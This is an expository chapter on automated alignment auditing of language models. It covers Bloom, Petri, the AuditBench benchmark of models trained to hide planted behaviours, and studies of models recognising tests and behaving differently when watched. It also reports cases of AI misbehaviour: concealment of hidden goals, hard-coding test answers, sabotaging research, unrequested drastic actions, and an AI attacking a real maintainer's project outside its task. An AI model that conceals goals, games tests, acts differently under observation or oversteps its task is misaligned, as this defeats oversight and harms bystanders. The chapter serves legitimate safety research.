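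An evaluation builder measures how often a known behaviour occurs. Given a description of flattery, for example, it designs the tests, writes and runs the code, and analyses the results. Anthropic's version had trouble mainly with subtle or rare behaviours. This gap is serious because a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations is also hard to measure by hand.

The breadth-first tester holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything that seems wrong. Anthropic developed it to assess its Claude 4 models and later released Petri, a tool of the same general kind. The tester's findings included what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a tendency of long conversations to drift into spiritual talk. Nobody would have known to ask an evaluation builder to measure that. But a broad search also produces many transcripts that are only potentially concerning,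 and a person has to review them.

Bloom, another open-source tool, is an evaluation builder. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide its work into four stages. A model first reads a description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes an account of what to look for. It then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. An agent plays each scenario with the target, and a judge model scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate:

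elicitation rate = transcripts scoring 7 or more / all transcripts

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including encouraging delusions and being biased towards choosing themselves. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model, 19,200 in all, and say the benchmarks took only a few days to devise and generate.

To check whether Bloom's measurements were valid, the researchers instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with ordinary models. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to do so.

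Bloom originally had no rollback, because conversations that an auditor has steered and restarted provide little evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents a later version, which generates the seeds and the rubric and then passes them to Petri's auditor and judge. The main difference between the two tools is now that a person writes Petri's scenarios or takes them from the library, whereas a model derives Petri Bloom's from the description of a behaviour.

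Neither is a good way to run the hiring audit, in which two applications must be identical except for the name. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom cannot guarantee that exactly one word changes between tests. They also advise against using it to check whether code works or a proof is correct, because the judge may not be able to tell. For the hiring assistant, an auditor could use a breadth-first tester to look for suspicious settings, then write a script to measure the gap in callbacks.

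### The choices that people still make

Somebody has to choose the seeds, the scoring dimensions, the rubric, the model versions and when to stop. Each choice can change the result even if the target stays the same.

The choice of seeds probably matters most. Suppose an audit has 100 seeds, 20 of which give the target a chance to flatter someone, and the target averages 0.5 for sycophancy on those and zero on the rest. Its overall sycophancy score is 0.10. Replacing ten of the 20 with seeds about sabotage lowers the score to 0.05. Anthropic acknowledges that the mix is "largely arbitrary" and says that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. But the mix can affect comparisons too. If one model flatters novelists and another flatters entrepreneurs, including more seeds about novelists can make the first model look worse.

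The wording within a seed also matters. Anthropic went back to the scenarios about company wrongdoing and changed one element at a time. With the original seed, GPT-5 scored about 0.25 for trying to report the company. When the researchers removed the instructions that gave it freedom to act on its own, the score fell below 0.05. An auditor who had used only the second version might have concluded that GPT-5 hardly ever tries to report wrongdoing.

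People also tend to keep the seeds that work. Anthropic advises brainstorming widely, trying rough drafts on a few models and dropping the drafts that seem unlikely to be informative. It sometimes includes older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at this stage because they misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the finished library contains more situations that tempt a model to misbehave than ordinary use does. This is another reason not to read the scores as rates of misbehaviour in practice.

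*AlphaPetri* proposes automating this step as well, arguing that hand-written seeds are expensive and reflect their authors' assumptions. Instead, a program searches for seeds and learns which directions are useful. Somebody would still have to define "useful" for the program, and the story of the invisible questions suggests how that could go wrong.

The dimensions determine which failures the judge records. Suppose the target praises Tom's speech and also claims to have read it aloud and timed it at nine minutes. This claim is a lie, and arguably a worse fault than the flattery. If the auditor had selected only the sycophancy dimension, the lie would not change the transcript's score. A person who read the transcript would notice the lie, but people mainly read the transcripts with high scores.

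The rubric then defines each dimension. If the target calls a dull speech heartfelt, and it is heartfelt, one rubric might count the praise as sycophantic because it leaves out an important fault, while another might count only praise that contradicts what the target said elsewhere. A small difference in the score can decide whether a conversation counts. The judge's 6 for the conversation about Tom's speech would fall below Bloom's threshold of 7, so Bloom's elicitation rate would treat it like a conversation in which the target had been entirely frank. For this reason, Meridian Labs tells users who change a rubric to score every model in the comparison again.

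There is better evidence about the choice of models, because Gupta and colleagues varied it. They asked several models to write political questions for a test of bias. GPT-5 wrote largely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote the most that leaned towards the Democrats. In another experiment, they kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the model that conducted the conversations. One target had instructions to become peppier as a conversation went on. It scored about 6 points higher than an ordinary model when the other models conducted the conversations, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. An auditor who chose GPT-5 could therefore have missed the behaviour.

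How much the evaluating model reasons can also affect the results. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by their bias towards themselves, and repeated the ranking with different settings. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversations. It was only 0.38 when they varied the amount of reasoning, which is low enough that the agreement could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, so that finding seems fairly reliable, but the order of the other three models is much less certain.

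One remedy is to use several models and see whether they agree. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran each of its 181 seeds with two auditor models and had three judge models score every transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. This costs more, and the models may share blind spots, but the result no longer depends on a single model. Using several models does not help with comparisons over time. If a company audits its new product with this year's auditor model and compares the result with last year's audit, both the product and the auditor model have changed.

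The easiest choice to overlook is when the auditor should stop. Suppose the target flatters the user in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent. An auditor that tries once will catch the flattery in 10% of audits, while one that tries ten times will catch it at least once in about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The statement "the target flattered the user in 65% of audits" would be true, but it would badly mislead readers who took 65% as the rate in normal use.

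Longer conversations do not always produce more failures. Gupta and colleagues found that the target's bias towards itself usually became less frequent when they allowed more than one turn, because the target could take back its first answer. The peppy model needs several turns to show any change, so a limit on turns that suits one behaviour can hide another.

An auditor that finds no failures also has to decide when to stop. If a target fails in 1% of conversations, an auditor that samples 300 of them at random has about a 5% chance of seeing no failure. Finding none in 300 is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%, but only for conversations like the ones tested, and the seeds determine what those are. Perez and colleagues made the same reservation in 2022, writing that finding no failures was evidence of low risk on the kinds of questions tested.

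## How much do automated auditors find when the answer is known?

An audit that finds nothing in 300 conversations may mean that the model is harmless, or that the auditor looked in the wrong places. Rereading the transcripts won't settle which, because they don't contain the failures the audit missed. Researchers therefore test auditors on planted flaws, such as the hidden objective that the four human teams looked for. AI agents can repeat such a test many times, so researchers can measure their success rate.

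### Three agents in 2025

Anthropic tested its investigator, evaluation builder and breadth-first tester on cases with known answers in July 2025. The results are hard to compare because each agent had a different task and definition of success.

| Agent | Planted flaw | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | One hidden objective, put in by training | The agent identifies the objective | 13% of single runs, 42% after pooling |
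| Evaluation builder | Ten behaviours, put in by instructions | The agent's test separates a model with the behaviour from one without it | 88% of runs |
| Breadth-first tester | Ten behaviours, put in by instructions | The behaviour appears in the agent's conversations | 7 of 10 behaviours |

The investigator had by far the hardest task, since it played the same game as the human teams. Each run took three to eight hours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a reading-group summary of the study (Boyer, 2025). The agent seemed to need either training-data search or interpretability tools to succeed, which is consistent with the failure of the human team that could not see the data. Anthropic also warns that it developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the agent might succeed less than 13% of the time on a hidden objective its developers had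 never seen.

Pooling raised the rate to 42%. By Boyer's account, the pooling agent started from ten reports chosen at random. If each run succeeds with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.13)ⁿ

which is about 75% for n = 10. The actual 42% is roughly what the formula gives for four runs.

The formula only gives the chance that at least one of the ten reports is correct, and the pooling agent still has to recognize a correct report. On average, 1.3 of the ten are correct, and 37% of the time exactly one is. An agent that recognized the correct conclusion only when at least two reports reached it would succeed 38% of the time. That is close to the real figure, though perhaps by coincidence.

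Pooling runs can also find less than the average success rate suggests when that average covers several targets. Suppose an agent finds the flaw in one model in 26% of runs and never finds the flaw in another. The average is again 13%, but ten runs on each model would find the flaw only 48% of the time on average, because extra runs don't help with the second model. This can't explain the shortfall in Anthropic's game, which had a single target, but it applies to any benchmark with many targets.

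The other two agents had easier targets, because researchers had written the ten behaviours into the system message instead of training them into the models. The evaluation builder mostly failed on three behaviours: self-promotion, hard-coding (writing code that only produces the answers a test checks for) and deliberately doing poor research. If it always succeeded on the other seven, its success rate on these three was about 60%. Giving the agent an example of the behaviour made its tests worse.

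The breadth-first tester ran each of 255 seeds twice and kept the 60 most worrying conversations. With only ten behaviours to find, a score of seven gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the detection rate. Boyer adds that the tester sometimes found a behaviour through the target's system message, which would not be possible if the model had learned the flaw in training.

### AuditBench

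In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a harder and much larger test with 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two methods for planting it and two for concealing it.

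Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents about its discovery in a fictional model called PRISM-4. At this stage an auditor could often have discovered the behaviour by asking about it. The models trained on documents admitted it in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to admit the behaviour, either by having them imitate cleaned-up answers or with a method that also penalized confessions. The method with penalties reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

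The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. Each attempt used one of 13 sets of tools, the simplest of which only let the agent chat with the target. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set, for a total of 11,648.

Three of the tools take the target out of its usual role as an assistant. The agent can write the first words of the target's answer (prefilling), have the target write the user's message (user sampling), or have it continue plain text outside any conversation (text completion). None of these helped when the agent used them on its own. They became the three best tools with scaffolding, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

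| Tools, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first published figure for the default agent was about 37%. The researchers later corrected a fault in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

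Success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. On the models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of attempts with the weaker concealment and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the conversation-trained models whose behaviour was best concealed, agents with extra tools often did worse than agents that could only chat.

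The behaviours that were easy to find were those that show in ordinary answers, such as flattery, self-promotion and encouraging the user to become attached. The default agent also identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It mostly missed behaviours that need a particular cue. For example, one model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is producing training data for another AI, so an agent that asks the model about its goals and values finds nothing unusual.

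The agent's success could depend heavily on its tools. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The default agent did not identify this in any of its 16 attempts, and another 16 would probably have failed too. The agent succeeded all 16 times with scaffolded user sampling, 14 times with activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words) and three times with sparse autoencoders.

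User sampling also exposed the model that favours Anthropic's staff. When made to write the user's turn, the model wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then claimed to work at various AI companies and saw that the model treated it differently depending on the company.

Automated agents can also miss flaws that a model doesn't conceal. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's automated agent, working alone, found only one of three saboteurs that made no attempt to hide.

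### What ten guesses do to the score

An AuditBench agent succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right, so its success rates look better than they would in a real audit. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could score 71% by picking ten at random, without sending the target any messages.

The agent did not have the list, but anybody might guess several items on it about a chatbot, including flattery, self-promotion and invented citations. An agent that always answered "flattery" would be right about all four flattery models, whatever it had seen. Luck is a much less likely explanation for finding the model that defends the dignity of inanimate objects. One could estimate the effect of luck by giving the agent an ordinary model and counting how many of the 14 behaviours its ten guesses matched.

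The allowance may also explain why self-promotion was easy for the AuditBench agent but difficult for Anthropic's evaluation builder. The agent only had to name the behaviour, while the evaluation builder had to show that the target promoted itself more than an ordinary model does. Bloom could not show this either.

If the default agent used all ten guesses every time, and no more than one was ever right, it made about 27 wrong guesses for each correct one, a precision of less than 4%. Allowing ten guesses distorts comparisons between tools less, since every tool set had the same allowance, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding how many people it needs to check the agent's findings.

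### Why good evidence often fails to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A judge model that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each tool output was strong evidence of it. Some tools that could provide relevant evidence did not improve the agent's results, and some made them worse.

Agents struggled partly because they hardly used the tools. They typically tried user sampling five to ten times and then went back to ordinary chat, even when instructed to use it often. With prefilling, they tended to start the target's answer with words it would probably have chosen anyway, which defeats the purpose. When scaffolding handled both decisions, success rose by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. For these three techniques, poor use seems to have limited success more than the techniques themselves did.

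Other tools distracted the agent. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its limited effort investigating these false leads. Petri's transcripts helped the agent identify the model that gives in to users who are wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for the default agent. But the agent relied on the transcripts so much that it explored less, and it found the concern for animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, down from 60. Petri's default seeds mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, so a seed library closer to the 14 behaviours might have done better.

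Agents also failed to interpret the evidence. For the model that hard-codes answers to tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features are a good clue for an auditor that already has the answer, as the judge model did. The agent, which did not, asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of giving the model an impossible programming task and checking whether it cheated.

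A more capable auditor would presumably do this step better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 is now well behind the strongest models, so the AuditBench scores probably underestimate what the best current agents would achieve on the same 56 models.

Greater ability helps less if the auditor never tries the cue that triggers the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only when the system message indicated that nobody would review their answers. They then tried ten standard attacks without that cue, half of which used prefilling, and collected 100 answers per attack from each model. Under these attacks, the models misbehaved no more often than control models without the hidden behaviour.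 A capable auditor might well think of telling the target that nobody is watching, but there are too many possible cues to try them all.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not be representative of flaws in real models, but defends using them because they give researchers a known answer to measure against. This defence holds as long as planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones. The same tool scored 31% on one kind of AuditBench model and roughly 85% on another, which suggests that the difficulty depends on how the flaw was planted.

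Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that the resulting models showed a given quirk about equally often, and then tried to detect the quirks with tools that read a model's internal activity.

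An investigator model using activation oracles identified the quirk in 41% of cases on average. The figure was only about 11% when the researchers had blended the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how a natural flaw arises. It averaged 16% for fresh models trained to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk. The models in the study had only about a billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to agents that rely on chat. Still, they are a reason to suspect that interpretability tools perform better on planted flaws than they would on real ones.

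Sheshadri and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by saying that nobody knows which training method best imitates a future model's flaws, so auditors should validate their tools on many kinds of model. This is sensible advice for choosing between tools, but auditors who follow it still won't know what success rate to expect on a real product.

Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 released models that follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. The researchers then built 163 models, each with one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They tested whether an auditing agent based on Gemma 4, a newer open model from Google, could find the biases. The agent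 did best on race and worst on age. When it could only chat with the target, it was much more successful if the target mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

The damage had no consistent effect on how visible the bias was. The bias was more visible in race-biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less visible in gender-biased models that had kept more of their chat quality. An auditor therefore cannot correct for the damage by adding or subtracting a few points.

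Some models with planted flaws also have flaws that nobody intended. The fault in the first version of AuditBench caused some models to continue past their answer and write the user's reply. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. An agent that reported it would have found a real defect but received no credit. In other models, the planted flaw may be too faint. For their own experiment, Kane and colleagues used only seven of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Alibaba's Qwen 3. They chose the seven by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the ordinary Qwen model.

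Natural flaws make a better test, but somebody has to find them first. A large automated search found one in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Alibaba model, which tends to claim that it has run code when it has not. Kane and colleagues trained the model on blatant examples of this behaviour while letting only a small part of the trainable parameters change. They expected a model that already had the tendency to learn the behaviour sooner. With 5% of these parameters, the model reached 64% of the score it got from full training. It reached 0% for two behaviours the search had not found, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. The method needs examples of the bad behaviour, so an auditor can use it to check for a suspected flaw but not to discover an unsuspected one.

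A newer auditor has also had some success with natural failures. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers built their system on Petri and used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, as both auditor and target. The auditor got the target to reproduce the misaligned behaviour from all four steps of the incident, although some steps took far more trials than others. However, the auditor had a short description of each behaviour, which it would not have had before the incident. The target was also a different model from the ones that carried out the break-in.

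There is less evidence about agents that look for natural flaws without such a description. Boyer reports that Anthropic's investigator discovered that production models would generate harmful content. Boyer also reports that it missed subtler behaviours, such as blackmail and taking too much initiative, which Anthropic could count as misses only because somebody had already found them.

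## Do machine-written tests measure what they are meant to?

When nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a model, an auditor has no list of planted flaws to check against and has to judge the quality of the tests directly. Tests written by an auditor model can be off topic, implausible or reworded versions of one another. They can also share the target's blind spots because both models had similar training.

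### Four kinds of invalid test

An off-topic test measures something other than what its instructions asked for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI research assistants would sabotage work on AI safety, and gave them ordinary research tasks for comparison. One of these tasks was to improve a model's mathematics. The auditor model sometimes turned it into a project to make a model do pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and some assistants refused to help. Anyone who saw only the refusals might have concluded that the assistants objected to research on mathematics. The people who wrote the auditor's instructions were partly responsible, because they told it to look for misbehaviour, and it tried to provoke some even with a harmless task.

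An implausible test puts the target in a situation that is unlikely to arise in real use. Souly and colleagues found that an auditor with too little guidance could give the target "suspiciously convenient" tools and return results that looked obviously fake. For example, an assistant that books hospital appointments might be given a tool for deleting the records of its own mistakes. If it doesn't use the tool, it may be honest, or it may have detected that the situation is unrealistic.

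Repetition makes an audit look larger than it is. A best man, a retiring teacher and a proud uncle may all ask about an overlong speech, but each test only shows whether the target will tell a proud author to cut something. Statisticians estimate how many independent tests a repetitive set is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of tests, m is the number of versions of each situation, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two versions of the same situation. If 100 tests consist of ten situations in ten versions each, and the correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 18 independent tests. Anthropic advises people who write seeds to drop redundant ideas early, but an auditor model can still fill in two different seeds with much the same story.

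A blind spot shared by the auditor and the target is the hardest fault to see in a transcript. Suppose both models learned from people who preferred encouraging answers. A user plans to remortgage a house to open a third cupcake shop, and the target calls the plan exciting. The auditor classifies the reply as ordinary friendliness, so it never writes a test in which encouragement does damage, and running it for another thousand tests probably won't produce one.

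There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied a related question. Six models produced transcripts based on real coding sessions, and each model then estimated the probability that each transcript was a test. The average estimate was 0.498 when the judge and the writer came from the same developer and 0.521 when they did not. Models therefore hardly favour their own family's writing when they judge realism. But two models from the same family could show no such favouritism and still overlook the same tests.

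### When the target recognizes the test

An implausible test does the most damage if the target notices. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects its behavior much as a visible police car affects how fast people drive. The audit's measurements may be accurate, but they describe how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

Li and colleagues point out that the bias can go either way, since a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experimental evidence that awareness changes behaviour, from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it showed more covert misbehaviour, and when they introduced thoughts about being in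 a test, it showed less.

Models mention quite often that they suspect a test. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These rates probably underestimate awareness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six models and found that, for each model, it could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts to some extent. The classifier may have detected only the format of the prompts, a possibility that *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) investigates in 37 open models. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model talked about being tested so often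 that the results would have been unreliable.

Souly and colleagues distinguish cues inherent in the task from cues in the environment around it. A test of whether a model will sabotage safety research has to offer an opportunity for sabotage, and few current users put a model in that position, so the target could reasonably suspect that it is being tested however skilled the auditor is. Environmental cues, such as an implausible user or an inconsistent tool result, are avoidable.

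To separate the effect of the environment from that of the test's subject, Souly and colleagues built a more realistic simulator on top of Petri. They had it re-create ordinary tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Models then compared a re-created session with a real one and said which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But all the models rated the sabotage scenarios, which ran in the same simulator, as more test-like than real sessions. Since the environment was fairly convincing, the subject of the scenarios probably made them seem like tests.

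Task cues matter less if the same task would look equally suspicious in real use, since the target would then behave the same way in the test and in real use. This argument works for tasks that models already do, but helps less with tasks that no model has done yet.

### Making the tests more convincing

In January 2026, Anthropic tried to remove the avoidable cues from Petri's scenarios. Petri 2.0 added a classifier, a model instructed to judge the plausibility of each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it. If a move looks too unrealistic, the classifier sends it back to be rewritten.

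Anthropic's researchers also edited the seeds by hand. They added names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent, and removed wording that implied a lack of oversight. They moved opportunities for misbehaviour to later, less conspicuous points in the conversation. A few seeds had an implausible premise, so they rebuilt the scenario around it.

To measure the effects, they ran Petri on ten targets. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%, so the human editing still helped when the classifier was in use. These are relative reductions. With both remedies, a model that had mentioned being in a test in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21%. If the two remedies worked independently, their combined reduction would be about 51% (1 − 0.783 × 0.628), so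 their effects seem to overlap only slightly.

Anthropic developed these changes by watching for explicit remarks about testing, and had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced unspoken suspicion. In the subtler scenarios, several targets took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had missed the opportunity among the mundane details, so the drop was not clear evidence of better behavior.

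In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, researchers tried to make the simulated user sound more human. They took opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a model write a short description of each. Other models learned from these pairs to turn a description into a message. The researchers then gave Petri's auditor one of these models as a tool and ran ten audits on each of five sycophancy scenarios.

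Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged realism by reading an audit alongside a real WildChat conversation in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation, then picking the one it thought was real. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. When it saw only the opening messages, it picked the audit 23% of the time without the generator and 47% with it. The generator made no improvement when the judge saw whole conversations.

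The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the generator, the share of transcripts in which the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7%. But it kept citing the harmful subject matter and the neat plot, writing in one case that users in a real crisis "rarely follow such a neat narrative arc". When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it also tended to cite harmful content, but it rarely cited a neat plot. Harmful content therefore seems to make the judge suspicious whether the user is real or simulated, while a neat plot is a sign of an audit. An auditor model steers the conversation towards a goal, and this becomes noticeable over thirty turns. The explanation rests on fifty audits per method and on a judge model's account of its own reasons, so it is only a good guess.

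In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used much more computation on every move. In their main version, the auditor drafts four candidates for its next move. A copy of the target criticizes each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the more realistic version. After two rounds, the four resulting drafts enter a knockout tournament, in which the copy again picks whichever looks most like real use.

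A copy of the target also compared each finished audit with real conversations from WildChat and real coding sessions. The table shows how often it mistook the audit for the real one, across up to 149 seeds.

| Target | Standard Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

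All four rates rose but stayed far below 50%, the rate for an undetectable audit. Using the target as critic and judge makes some sense, since the audit has to seem realistic to the target. But nobody checked the target's realism judgements against human ones, and a target could deliberately give bad advice so that it could keep recognizing tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

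Making the tests more realistic also made them drift off topic. For GPT-5.5, the score for following the seed's purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73. As critic, GPT-5.5 mentioned that purpose only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and in a small trial the score recovered when Opus 4.8 replaced it. The drift is not very surprising, because leaving out the sabotage is the easiest way to make a sabotage test resemble ordinary work. The realism gains persisted among seeds that stayed on topic, so drift cannot explain all of the gains.

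The more realistic tests revealed different failures. In standard audits, GPT-5.5 often did something drastic, such as emailing a regulator, when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and nobody to talk to. The revised audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Its overall score for concerning behaviour improved, while Sonnet 4.6's got worse. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm that a plausible boss had placed inside routine work, although it had refused when the harm was stated openly in the standard audits. The less realistic tests therefore seem to have overstated GPT-5.5's faults and understated Sonnet 4.6's, at least as a guide to ordinary use.

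An auditor could instead spend the same budget on longer audits with many restarts. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this by raising the turn limit from 30 to 235. The worst branch of each long audit showed more alarming behaviour than the revised audits. But even the most realistic branch passed as real only 18% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for revised audits on the same subset of seeds. More restarts are the better choice for an auditor who wants to see a model's worst behaviour, unless the model might be behaving well because it has recognized the test.

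Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran target models inside the coding programs that customers use, so that the standing instructions and tool definitions were genuine. The share of coding audits that passed as real rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but reached no more than 3% for the other four models. They then started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, so that the task itself would not reveal the test. With any single method, fewer than 20% of these re-creations passed as real for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had come much closer to fooling the models of late 2025 on similar tasks. The two studies differ too much to compare cleanly, but newer models may well be noticing more signs that they are being tested.

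### Telling the target that its victim is real

An accident during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is relevant to whether a target would behave better if a test convinced it completely. In July 2026, AISI researchers were testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated persona, so it had mistaken a real situation for part of a test.

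Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulator without internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements or pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. In a separate branch, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

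The additions changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. After about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, at about the same rate. With all 16 additions, it did so in all 25 replays (95% confidence interval about 86% to 100%).

When the researchers also added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. That is still too many, but the drop suggests the model had been taking the summary into account all along. The model usually stopped when the attack was explicitly forbidden, but not when it had only facts that should have led it to the same conclusion.

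These results make it harder to excuse a harmful act in a simulated audit on the grounds that the target knew nobody would get hurt, because Mythos 5 acted the same way when it had every reason to think somebody would. A model's claim to be in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that such claims appear in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the target says it is in a simulation.

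But the replays of Mythos 5 do not show that realism is unimportant. They were simulations themselves, so the researchers controlled what the target read but could not be sure what it believed. The experiment also started from a model that was already misbehaving. Auditors should probably worry more about a model that passes a test because it recognizes that it is being tested, and the experiment did not examine that case.

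Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem in a second experiment, using 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident. Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs. A later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5 had considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models considered this far more often, so the researchers could not tell whether these models were better behaved or better at spotting the test.

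Test awareness also complicated the result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It reached the final stage in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It might therefore have been more careful on the real internet, though the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

### Do people write better tests?

A model can apparently recognize a test even when people wrote it. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of models taking benchmarks, many of which developers use to assess new models, and 333 transcripts from real use, then had twelve models judge which were tests. Most of the benchmark transcripts came from chat-style tests, which are largely fixed sets of questions that researchers compiled. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Models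 had also recognized the résumé comparison with four names, which people had designed, as a test.

The WildChat study suggests that people write more natural messages than an unaided auditor model does, since the judge preferred the real opening message 77% of the time. But those people were users who wanted something from a chatbot. Someone testing a chatbot has a purpose, like an auditor model, and may steer the conversation just as visibly. Even perfectly natural messages from a human tester would arouse suspicion if they were about a harmful subject, because the judge was wary of that subject even in real conversations.

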